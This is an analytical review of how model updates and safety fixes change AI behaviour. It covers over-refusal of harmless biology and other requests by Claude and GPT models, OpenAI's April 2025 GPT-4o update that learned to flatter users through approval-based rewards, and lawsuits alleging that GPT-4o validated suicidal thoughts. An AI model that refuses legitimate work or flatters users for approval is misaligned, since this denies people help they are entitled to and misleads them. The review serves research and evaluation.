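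Results from other companies' models suggest that detection can improve without this much loss of usefulness. During the three months in which SecureBio was finishing its study, Google added refusals at the API level, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30%, while it answered as many harmless prompts as before. The biology software company LatchBio reported in *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* that Grok 4.6 detected malicious intent without any erroneous refusals. But Gemini had more room to improve than Claude. The last few dangerous requests may be much harder to catch without false refusals, and SecureBio found that the models with the strongest safeguards answered somewhat fewer harmless questions.

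### A change in the model or in the filter around it

The name "Opus 4.7" covers both a trained model and the checks that Anthropic runs around it. Much of the evidence suggests that the checks produced the refusals. Every Claude refusal in the control set was a content-filter response, not text written by the model. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 also gave different outcomes in only six of 703 matched trials, although the team used a setting that makes a model's answers vary. A shared filter would explain such close agreement better than two models independently producing the same outcomes.

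Weidener and colleagues also tested 36 of the prompts under different instructions. When they told Amazon's Nova Pro to decline anything that might help someone make a biological weapon, its refusals rose from almost none to 87%. Opus 4.7's refusals stayed between 94% and 100% under all the instructions they tried. Most of the Claude refusals in this experiment were again filter responses. Telling the system that the user was an accredited researcher raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of harmless requests from 42% to 62%.

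Weidener and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that Claude's refusals look like standard messages and not case-by-case reasoning, because the judging process assigned the reason "safety policy" to 99.8% of them. But their scoring rules automatically give that label to every filtered response, so the figure may largely reflect the filtering itself.

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested models that carried out research tasks with software tools, and also found that the API refused more often than the model did in most set-ups. The Opus models were the strictest, both on legitimate research and on tasks with a concealed hazard. The later Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still refused a third of RefusalBench's requests about human proteins, although Anthropic (2025) had described the deployment measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4 as "narrowly focused".

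If the filter is responsible, the damage is easier to undo than if the model's weights had changed. The result would then describe Opus 4.7 as Anthropic served it in May 2026, and the same model could behave differently a month later. Its successor, Opus 4.8, already behaved differently, refusing 57% of the harmless requests in the updated results for Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, still well above the 33% of Opus 4.6. The company had to replace two of its three judges before testing Opus 4.8, but that matters less if most refusals come from the filter, because no judge has to interpret those.

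### GPT-4o and the missing empathy

Many users who protested against the retirement of GPT-4o said that its successors had lost its empathy, which is harder to measure than refusals. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks, loneliness and attachment to a chatbot. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's ten messages for each conversation. The researchers ran every script five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 210 conversations and 2,100 responses. An AI judge scored each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

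Average empathy scores were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, and the differences were not statistically significant. The differences were significant in the eight mental health conversations, but there the newer models scored higher, contrary to the complaint. Scores for crisis detection, which means recognizing danger and responding suitably, rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini. Advice safety scores fell from 9.70 to 9.28.

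Differences within conversations were larger than the differences between the averages. In a script portraying a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis score fell to an average of 3.6 at the second and third messages, and in two of the five runs the model failed to recognise the crisis at that stage. GPT-5-mini never averaged below 7.8. In the panic-attack script, by contrast, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini only 7.64. The scoring rules penalise advice that a professional should give, so some users may have found GPT-5-mini's lower-scoring answers more helpful. Each script was run only five times, so these cases are better treated as examples than as precise measurements.

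The study seems large enough for its non-significant difference in empathy to be informative. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, treating the conversations as independent, suggests that GPT-4o's empathy score could be at most about 0.1 points higher than GPT-5-mini's. The main weakness is what the score measures. The median was 9 out of 10 for all three models, which leaves little room to separate a kind reply from a memorable one. The judge also looked for emotional attunement and validation but did not score humour, playfulness or a familiar turn of phrase, and people may mean any of these when they call a chatbot warm.

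No human rated the responses. The scoring tool, EmpathyC, belongs to a company that the first author founded, and a comparison with clinicians' ratings was still under way when the paper appeared. Keeman and Keeman cite earlier work in which apologetic wording alone could change which answer an AI judge rated safer. If the judge gives higher scores to phrases that sound caring, models trained to produce such phrases will all score about the same.

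The choice of models is another problem. Keeman and Keeman describe GPT-5-mini as the default for free users, but it is a smaller version of GPT-5, and subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o were offered larger models. The team also reached every model through the API with its own instruction to be "warm, helpful, and honest", so the tests left out ChatGPT's memory, router and standing instructions. The paper lists the older model only as GPT-4o, but in the API that name referred to a different version from the one ChatGPT users knew.

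*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) shows that a model's answers can differ greatly between its API and its ordinary website. The researchers asked models on both to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 15 through the API and 36 on the website. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 75 through the API but answered 0 in 13 of 15 runs on the website. GPT-5.2 Chat gave nearly the same rating on both, so an API test sometimes reflects how a model behaves on its website, but auditors can't assume this in advance.

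Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remember a model's best moments. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied more than GPT-5-mini's, so it may have produced more exceptional replies as well as more poor ones. Yet o4-mini's scores varied even more, and it had no comparable following. They reply that few consumers talked to o4-mini, which is plausible but untested. Their study is reasonable evidence that the newer models did not become worse at acknowledging feelings in words, but weak evidence that the protesters were mistaken about losing something.

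### False refusals and creativity after GPT-4o

*When Better Means Less* (2026) covers some of what the empathy scores omit, and uses more suitable models. It compares chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias for the version in ChatGPT, with GPT-5.1 Chat and GPT-5.2 Chat, two replacements OpenAI recommended to developers. The researchers collected 2,310 responses on 2 February 2026, eleven days before the retirement. Their prompts included ordinary benchmark questions, emotional and hostile messages, nine longer conversations and 60 questions designed to reveal false refusals.

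In an automatic count, false refusal rates ranged from 4.0% to 17.7% across the three models. Readers have attributed the lower rate to GPT-4o and the higher to GPT-5.2. The abstract describes the rates as escalating but does not attach 17.7% to either successor, so the second attribution is an inference. If the 527 answers were evenly divided, each model gave about 176, and the rates correspond to roughly 7 and 31 refusals. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it rests on 60 questions that each model answered about three times.

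Five AI judges then applied a stricter definition that included borderline refusals. By their count, the refusal rate rose from 15.2% for the older model to 42.8% for the newer one. The newer model therefore refused more often under both definitions, but the increase was more than fourfold under the first and less than threefold under the second. None of these rates apply to everyday use, because the questions were written to provoke refusals.

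The changes in style were at least as large. The share of responses with fully original creative content fell from 34.3% to 5.1%, and exclamation marks became up to 33 times rarer. Scores on the standard benchmark questions did not differ significantly, so someone who used GPT-4o for fiction or banter could have lost a great deal without the scores showing it. The researchers attribute both the false refusals and the lost creativity to safety checks triggered by keywords rather than meaning. Outside testing cannot confirm that explanation, because the successors differ from GPT-4o in many other ways.

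Newer models were also more engaged and more aware of context in the longer conversations. The description on the GitHub page for *When Better Means Less* omits these improvements and states that the GPT-5 series "lost 6.7x creativity and gained 4.4x false refusals". Both ratios are consistent with the study's percentages. The page is labeled "keep4o", the slogan of the campaign to save GPT-4o, so the study reached the campaign's audience as evidence for its case. The label does not show how widely campaigners used the study.

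The study's record on Zenodo, a public research archive, lists one affiliation as "Independent Researcher" and the other as "Anthropic", a direct competitor of OpenAI. This is a potential conflict of interest and a reason for someone without a stake in either company to repeat the test, though it does not establish that Anthropic commissioned or approved the work.

### Newer models that refused less

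Other audits found the opposite trend. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared four older models with their successors on 726 prompts that specialists had written to elicit harmful answers. Half the prompts included an image. Human annotators, who did not know which model had produced an answer, gave 82,256 ratings from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". They also marked default refusals, in which a model simply declined to help.

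The table shows percentages of all ratings, worked out from the study's counts. Serious harm combines the two highest ratings.

| Older → newer model | Default refusal | Any harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 62.8 → 0.4 | 19 → 27 | 9.4 → 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 12.9 → 1.4 | 11 → 19 | 3.2 → 4.4 |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 2.1 → 0.8 | 62 → 55 | 37.6 → 29.2 |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31.1 → 40.0 | 39 → 34 | 20.5 → 18.2 |

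GPT-5 almost never gave a flat refusal. In 73% of ratings, annotators judged that it had engaged with the request harmlessly. Its answers were harmful slightly more often than GPT-4o's, but the harm was mostly mild, and serious harm became less common. Claude's default refusals also fell, while serious harm rose slightly. Different groups of annotators rated the two generations, so small differences deserve caution. Ford and colleagues write that Claude had the highest refusal rates in both phases, but their own counts contradict this.

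The prompts were attempts to obtain something harmful, so these refusals are not false refusals, and a fall in their number does not mean that harmless requests were refused less often. The results are compatible with the rise in Claude's refusals of protein design because the two studies tested different models and subjects. One compares Sonnet models on prompts about crime, disinformation and unethical behaviour, while the other compares later Opus models on biology, where a dedicated filter may determine whether a request is refused.

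A newer model can refuse one prompt less often and others more often. Scarso and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Chat refused to rate the ethnonationalist claim in 6 of 20 runs in November 2025 and 3 of 20 in February 2026, while GPT-5.2 Chat never refused. An auditor who used only that prompt would have called the newer model more permissive, even though in the same month *When Better Means Less* found that OpenAI's newer chat models refused more harmless questions than GPT-4o did.

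## Measured effects on people and products when a model changes

Audits show how a model's answers change but not how people respond. A user whose request is refused may rephrase it, turn to something else or leave. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used old chatbot logs to estimate how often a refusal makes people leave.

To test the effect of refusals directly, a company would have to refuse some users at random and answer the rest, including some risky requests it would normally refuse. Firms that build on another company's model can't adjust its refusals. Kireyev instead used the randomness already present in conversation logs, where a model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. One request for an imaginary episode based on the film *Encanto* appeared word for word in ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which refused nine times and complied once.

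### Estimating the effect of a refusal

The logs came from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and covered about 354,000 conversations with 15 models. An AI judge labelled whether the first answer in each conversation was a refusal, and Kireyev recorded whether the user then wrote again. To compare similar prompts, the study represented each opening prompt by 1,024 numbers that capture its meaning and by a risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool. It kept only prompts scoring above 0.01 for risk, where refusals are concentrated.

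The study estimates

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1].

T = 1 marks a conversation the AI model refused, and Y is 1 if the user writes again and 0 if not. Y(1) is what the user does after a refusal, Y(0) is what the same user would have done after an answer, and E is the average over the refused conversations. Nobody can observe Y(0) for a refused conversation, so a statistical model predicts it from similar conversations. For one refused *Encanto* request, it predicted a 29% chance that the user would have written again after an answer. The user left, so that conversation counts as a loss of 0.29. The method then corrects the predictions by checking them against conversations the AI model did answer, with most weight on prompts it was likely to refuse.

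The adjustment matters because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever reply they get. With the open model Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal than after an answer. The adjustment reduced the gap to 3 points, which could be due to chance.

Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of model and dataset. Seven showed a statistically significant loss:

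| Model | Conversations | Change in share of users who wrote again (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, extra risky prompts | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, extra risky prompts | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, extra risky prompts | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
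| GPT-4o | WildChat, general traffic | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, extra risky prompts | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |

For scale, between 36 and 41% of users wrote again when the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered them. The other six combinations showed no clear effect, but some estimates were much more precise than others. The interval for GPT-4.1-mini runs from −0.7 to +0.3, so any effect was tiny, while the interval for GPT-3.5 runs from −5.9 to +22.2, which is too wide to rule out either a decrease or a large increase.

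The two GPT-4o rows describe the same snapshot on the same website, so the effect of a refusal depends partly on who is asking. The total loss also depends on how often the model refuses. GPT-4 refused 4% of the risky prompts in its sample, and the share of conversations that continued was 17.4 points lower after a refusal, a loss of about 7 continued conversations per thousand risky prompts. The November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo lost less per refusal but refused 16%, so it lost about 22 per thousand. This comparison is rough because the two samples come from different months and different users. Still, a fix that adds many refusals can drive away more people even if each refusal is less likely to make someone leave.

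### Assumptions and the age of the models

The estimates depend on the assumption that, once prompts match in meaning and risk, nothing else affects both the refusal and the user's decision to leave. A hostile tone that the 1,024 numbers don't capture could affect both. Such a hidden factor could overturn the matched-comparison results for four of the seven losses only if it more than tripled the odds of a refusal, but the results for the other three are less secure.

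The method also requires a model that sometimes answers and sometimes refuses similar prompts, which makes the strictest safeguards the hardest to study this way. Kireyev excluded Llama-2-13b-chat because it refused 68% of the risky prompts it received, often so predictably that there was little to compare. The filter around recent Claude models would pose the same problem, since Weidener and colleagues found its decisions on biology prompts very consistent.

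The conversations took place between April 2023 and July 2025, and the newest model was GPT-4.1-mini. The only two Claude models were from 2023 and had too little data for a precise estimate. Many users of both websites were enthusiasts and testers. The study compares refusals with answers from the same model version, so it doesn't compare successive versions. It counts people who stopped writing in a conversation, not people who cancelled a subscription. It gives a plausible range for the effect of each added refusal, but no estimate for any safety fix made in 2026.

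### When a user leaves after a refusal

A refusal works as intended when someone gives up on getting help with a crime, but the provider loses a legitimate use when a nurse gives up on asking about a dangerous dose. Kireyev's figures combine both outcomes. The cut-off for risk is so low that the pool includes an exam question about a compressed facial nerve as well as attempts to get a model to break its rules.

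Users who keep writing after a refusal aren't necessarily satisfied, though a company that judged its refusals by how many users kept writing would count their conversations as successes. An AI judge classified 3,046 messages that followed a refusal. Of those that contained any text, 58% repeated or rephrased the request. Another 20% tried to pressure or trick the model into complying, compared with 6.5% of the messages that followed an answer. With GPT-3.5, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model try again, and in a spot check the model often produced what it had just refused.

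Kireyev argues that the true loss of satisfied users is at least as large as the measured losses, and warns operators not to optimise for engagement alone. To separate prevented harm from lost use, someone would have to sort the refused requests by whether a safe answer existed and count the users who left in each group. Even then, the logs would not show whether users got the withheld answer from another chatbot.

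### Why a better model can make its users do worse

Users can see when a model refuses, but they may not notice that an update has changed which answers are reliable, and may go on trusting the wrong ones. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions, even though the software is more accurate.

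In one experiment, paid online workers played a game in which an AI assistant called Marvin labelled boxes as defective or not. A worker who accepted Marvin's label earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead compute the correct label, which neither earned nor lost money. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every label earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

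After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. In one group, Marvin still made errors only on the kinds of boxes it had got wrong before, such as small blue squares. Those teams earned more than teams with no update. In another group, Marvin also began to make errors on boxes it had previously got right, and those teams earned less than they would have with the old Marvin. Their results then stabilised as the workers learned the new error pattern.

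In an extreme case, the update could cut a worker's earnings on 100 boxes from $3.20 to 20 cents. A worker who knows the old pattern perfectly accepts 80 of the boxes and earns $3.20. If all 15 of the new version's errors fall among those 80 and the worker keeps accepting them, the 65 correct labels earn $2.60 and the 15 wrong ones cost $2.40. The published chart of the real results shows a smaller disruption.

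Marvin's partners relearned quickly because they saw after every box whether they had been right. A person who asks a chatbot for legal or medical information may not find out for months, if ever, whether the answer was right. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls the resulting problem "update opacity", meaning that users cannot understand how or why an update changed a system. A doctor who gets different diagnoses for two identical patients, one before an update and one after, can't easily tell which is right, because the newer version isn't always better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and that just telling them about an update can help repair trust after a failure.

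### Negative flips and compatibility

Auditors count the tasks that an update breaks as negative flips. Bansal and colleagues measure the same thing from the other side with a compatibility score:

C = (tasks both versions get right) / (tasks the old version got right).

In an invented example with 100 tasks, the old version gets 80 right and the new one gets 85 right, of which 72 are the same tasks. The new version has gained 13 tasks (85 − 72) and lost 8 (80 − 72). Those 8 are the negative flips, and the compatibility score is 72/80, or 0.9. Headline accuracy rises by five points, but a user who relied on the old version for all 80 tasks would find that one in ten no longer works.

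Published rates of negative flips are not always comparable. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides by all tasks, which gives 8% in this example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the tasks the old version got right, which gives 10%, or 1 − C.

Training alone does not produce compatible updates, meaning ones that stay correct on the cases the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000. One that predicted deaths in hospital became clearly more accurate, but its compatibility score was only 0.40, which means it got 60% of the previously correct cases wrong. They then penalized such errors during training. A moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but a strong one limited how much the new version improved.

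Language models show the same pattern. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates above 60% in the worst cases, with more flips when the overall improvement was small. Sheng and Lu compared five pairs of successive open-weight models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points, but on a set of 164 programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 that its predecessor had solved. The old model's confidence was a poor predictor of which problems the new one would fail, so users would have had little warning.

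Keeping the old version available is only a partial remedy. Sheng and Lu tried using the old model for the 10% of requests that looked most likely to succeed on it but fail on the new one. This produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of three trials, because the old model also failed some requests that the new one would have handled.

### Making a working model more cautious

Most of these updates were general upgrades, but Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, studied something closer to a safety fix. Zhang started with a small model that answered multiple-choice questions about images, tried several ways to make it choose "none of the above" when a question had no valid answer, and counted how many of 5,626 answerable questions it stopped getting right.

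One method lowered accuracy on the answerable questions by only 0.37 points, a net change from losing 62 correct answers and gaining 41. Training the model directly to abstain made it much more cautious but lost 140 correct answers and gained 33.

Another method left the model unchanged. A simple classifier estimated whether each question was answerable, and when the estimate fell below a threshold, the system replaced the model's answer with "none of the above". Zhang used separate questions to set the threshold as high as possible without losing more than an agreed share of the model's original correct answers. The table compares the methods.

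| Method | Unanswerable questions handled correctly (%) | Old correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.6 | 0 |
| Threshold allowing no losses | 61.9 | 0 |
| Threshold allowing 0.5% losses | 74.1 | 8 |
| Training to abstain | 87.5 | 140 |
| Classifier's default threshold | 92.2 | 298 |

The last row uses the same classifier as the two threshold rows above it, so the difference comes entirely from where Zhang set the threshold. A provider could tune a safety filter the same way, by first deciding how many good answers it is willing to lose. The actual loss can exceed that limit. When Zhang allowed a loss of 1%, the loss on new questions was 1.24%. The approach also depends on knowing the right answers in advance, which is easy in a multiple-choice test and much harder for ordinary conversations. If the underlying model changes, the provider has to set the threshold again.

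### An audio model replaced during a study

The same applies to products that rely on a tested model. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could recognise children by their voices. A company might use such a model to decide who gets a child-safe version of its product. In May 2026, during data collection, OpenAI retired one of the models, GPT-4o Audio Preview, and replaced it with gpt-audio.

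The team had already tested the old model on half-minute recordings of children aged 8 to 11. The model answered readily and wrongly judged the speaker to be over 13 in only 2.5% of its answers. On six-second clips from the same group, the error rate was 42.5%, so even the original validation applied only to longer recordings.

The researchers gave both models a separate set of short clips of children aged 5 to 10 speaking. When asked whether the speaker was over 13, the old model refused to answer in 94% of attempts, and the new model refused in all 924. The new model also refused every time it was asked whether the speaker was over 18. When asked to estimate the speaker's age, it either refused or offered to help and asked for the clip it had already been sent.

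A product using this check would have received ordinary text replies, with no error code or warning. Its results would have depended on its rule for missing answers. It would have classified every child in the test correctly if the rule treated users without an answer as children, and every child incorrectly if it treated them as adults. Neither result would have measured the model's ability to judge age, and the earlier tests no longer applied to the model in use.

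Nobody has shown that this replacement was a safety fix. Stewart and colleagues give no reason for the retirement, and they could not rule out a technical fault that kept the audio from reaching the new model. They also never tested the new model on the longer recordings that the old one had handled well. A company that had built an age check on the old model would face the same problem whatever OpenAI's reason. Stewart and colleagues advise such companies to name the exact model and test date in any safety claim, and to repeat the test on a schedule.

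## Case report: GPT-4o from rollback to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other model since the original ChatGPT, by Wu's calculation. Between April 2025 and February 2026, the company rolled back an update to it, removed it, restored it, diverted some of its conversations to other models, and retired it from ChatGPT. Because one company made all these decisions about one model, they are easier to compare than cases from different providers.

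### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company later acknowledged that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. It had not announced the update because it expected the difference to be subtle.

The update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had limited this tendency.

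In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to favour flattery although neither answer's scores on the two signals have changed.

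OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before releasing the update. Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good. Safety tests focused on what a malicious user might do with the model and included some questions about suicide and health. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Only the fourth check, in which expert staff talked to the model, raised any doubt. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. None of the tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty, even though staff had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the experts' impressions and later called this "the wrong call".

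The A/B test was a weak safeguard because, like the new reward signal, it relied on users' immediate approval. A version that had learned to win approval would therefore do well in the test too. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* places the failure in a month when, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. More time might have helped the expert testers make their case, but the automated tests would still have missed the fault because none of them measured it.

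OpenAI began the rollback on Monday 28 April. After only a few days, users lost a version that people in the A/B test had rated well. This time the company explained itself at length. It promised to announce even subtle updates, add sycophancy tests, and let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results looked good.

The rollback removed only what the April update had added. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Altman and other company leaders had already received an influx of puzzling emails in March from people who were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents brought the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, died on 11 April, two weeks before the update. If GPT-4o contributed to his death, it did so through versions in service before the update, and the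 rollback returned users to the last of those.

### Removal and restoration in August 2025

On Thursday 7 August OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, o3 and other models from ChatGPT without warning. Wu notes that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy in the launch demonstration. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes subscribers whose work routines were disrupted, and others who suspected that GPT-5 was automatically sending their questions to cheaper, weaker models. Some users also felt a personal loss. One wrote, in a Reddit post that received 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life.

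By Sunday Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back. He wrote that suddenly removing models people depended on in their workflows "was a mistake", and said ChatGPT would start showing which model was answering. According to ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*, he also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI kept GPT-5 as the default but let users choose between faster and slower modes, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported. GPT-4o came back only for paying subscribers, although it had also been the default for free users until that week.

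In a post shortly before the launch, OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, although it called such cases rare. The August removal therefore had some safety benefit, whether or not OpenAI intended it as a safety fix, and restoring the model gave up part of that benefit.

The company resisted its users' preferences in April but followed them in August. It had reason to treat the two cases differently, because the April ratings were quick reactions from people who had barely used the new version, while many who complained in August had relied on GPT-4o for months and could name what they had lost. But long use does not show that a model is good for someone. People may be loyal to a chatbot because it helps them or because it tells them what they want to hear, and their complaints can look the same in either case.

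### The router of September 2025

OpenAI's next fix, the router for sensitive conversations, kept GPT-4o available but let other models answer some of the messages sent to it. OpenAI announced on 2 September that the router would apply "regardless of which model a person first selected". In the company's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

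Routing could also partly address a weakness OpenAI had described a week earlier. ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. It might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, then give an unsafe answer many messages later. A router that checks every message can switch to a safer model even then, if it detects the danger.

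By the time users noticed the system in late September, its scope had grown. The Decoder points out that the original announcement gave acute distress as its example, while Turley's statement covered any "sensitive and emotional topics". One user's tests suggested that ChatGPT often diverted harmless emotional or personal messages, and questions about the model's own persona, to a stricter model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Other users reported similar results. Such tests can show that harmless messages were diverted, but not how often this happened in ordinary use, and OpenAI's announcements give no rate.

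Subscribers had just regained GPT-4o when the router took it away again in some of the conversations they had wanted it for. Altman had promised in August that ChatGPT would display the model in use, but the router switched models without notice in the chat. OpenAI kept the router after the complaints, and on 27 October it listed the rerouting of sensitive conversations from other models among its safety improvements.

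### What OpenAI's own figures show about harm

The same October announcement contains the company's most detailed evidence about conversations that might involve harm. The first two columns of figures below show estimates of how common these conversations were. The third shows how clinicians compared an updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and the last shows automated scores for the updated GPT-5 and its predecessor.

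| Subject | Users per week | Messages | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o | Compliance with OpenAI's standards, earlier → updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The two tests in the first row also covered other mental health problems, such as isolated delusions.

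The prevalence estimates cover all of ChatGPT at a time when GPT-5 was the default, so they do not show how many of these users were talking to GPT-4o. They also count signs of distress or attachment, not harm that a chatbot caused. Someone who mentions a suicide plan to ChatGPT may have had the plan before the conversation, which may have helped, made no difference or made things worse.

The clinicians' ratings bear more directly on GPT-4o. They cover just over 1,800 responses to difficult conversations, and GPT-4o did worse in all three subjects. OpenAI chose the conversations, defined what counted as undesired and recruited the clinicians, so the result is not independent. The company also published the reductions without the underlying rates. A 52% reduction could mean a fall from 50 undesired answers in a hundred to 24, or from 10 to about 5. Neither rate would apply to ordinary use,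 because the conversations were chosen to be difficult. Keeman and Keeman's independent audit also found better crisis detection in a newer model, GPT-5-mini, which makes the direction of OpenAI's result more credible.

The last column complicates the case for removing GPT-4o in August and moving its users to GPT-5, because the earlier GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in only 27% of the hard mental health conversations. That test did not include GPT-4o, however, and OpenAI had separately reported that GPT-5 handled such emergencies better than GPT-4o did. By October, GPT-5 had improved substantially, which strengthened the safety argument for switching.

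Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much harm came from leaving GPT-4o available between August and February. The calculation would require rates of harm for each model, and even those would be hard to interpret, because people already attached to a chatbot were more likely to make the effort to select GPT-4o. A higher rate of attachment among its users would therefore not prove that the model caused it.

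### The lawsuits

The lawsuits describe individual cases in far more detail than the company's percentages do, but their claims are allegations. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Edelson PC (2026), the family's law firm, the parents allege that over months of conversations GPT-4o cultivated a psychological dependence, validated Adam's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

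In November two advocacy groups, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, filed seven more lawsuits in California. The claims include wrongful death, assisted suicide, negligence and product liability (MLex, *California litigation over chatbot safety*). *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025) reports on one of the deaths. In December the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft after her son killed her and then himself. The heirs blame ChatGPT for the delusions that led to both deaths (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*).

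A California judge agreed in early February 2026 to coordinate 12 of the suits so that one court could handle their common questions. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* describes the coordinated cases as arising from GPT-4o. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) describes all 12 as wrongful-death suits, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which summarizes the motion behind the order, counts five wrongful-death claims among the eight cases it discusses. The people who died were aged 16 to 48, and two were minors.

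Lawsuits continued after OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT. In July, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reported on a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more private suits in October, which are expected to join the coordinated cases. Eight states sued OpenAI separately on the same day.

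By 1 December 2026 the coordinated group before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Not all of them concern GPT-4o. One involves Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose reported conversations with ChatGPT about suicide took place in March and April 2026. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so a later model very probably wrote the replies. If the family's account is right, retiring GPT-4o did not end the kind of failure alleged in the earlier suits.

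A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable without having been careless, whereas a negligence claim requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, while the families argue that it is a product and that its designers made it defective by putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety. The alleged defect is close to the warmth that subscribers had asked OpenAI to restore.

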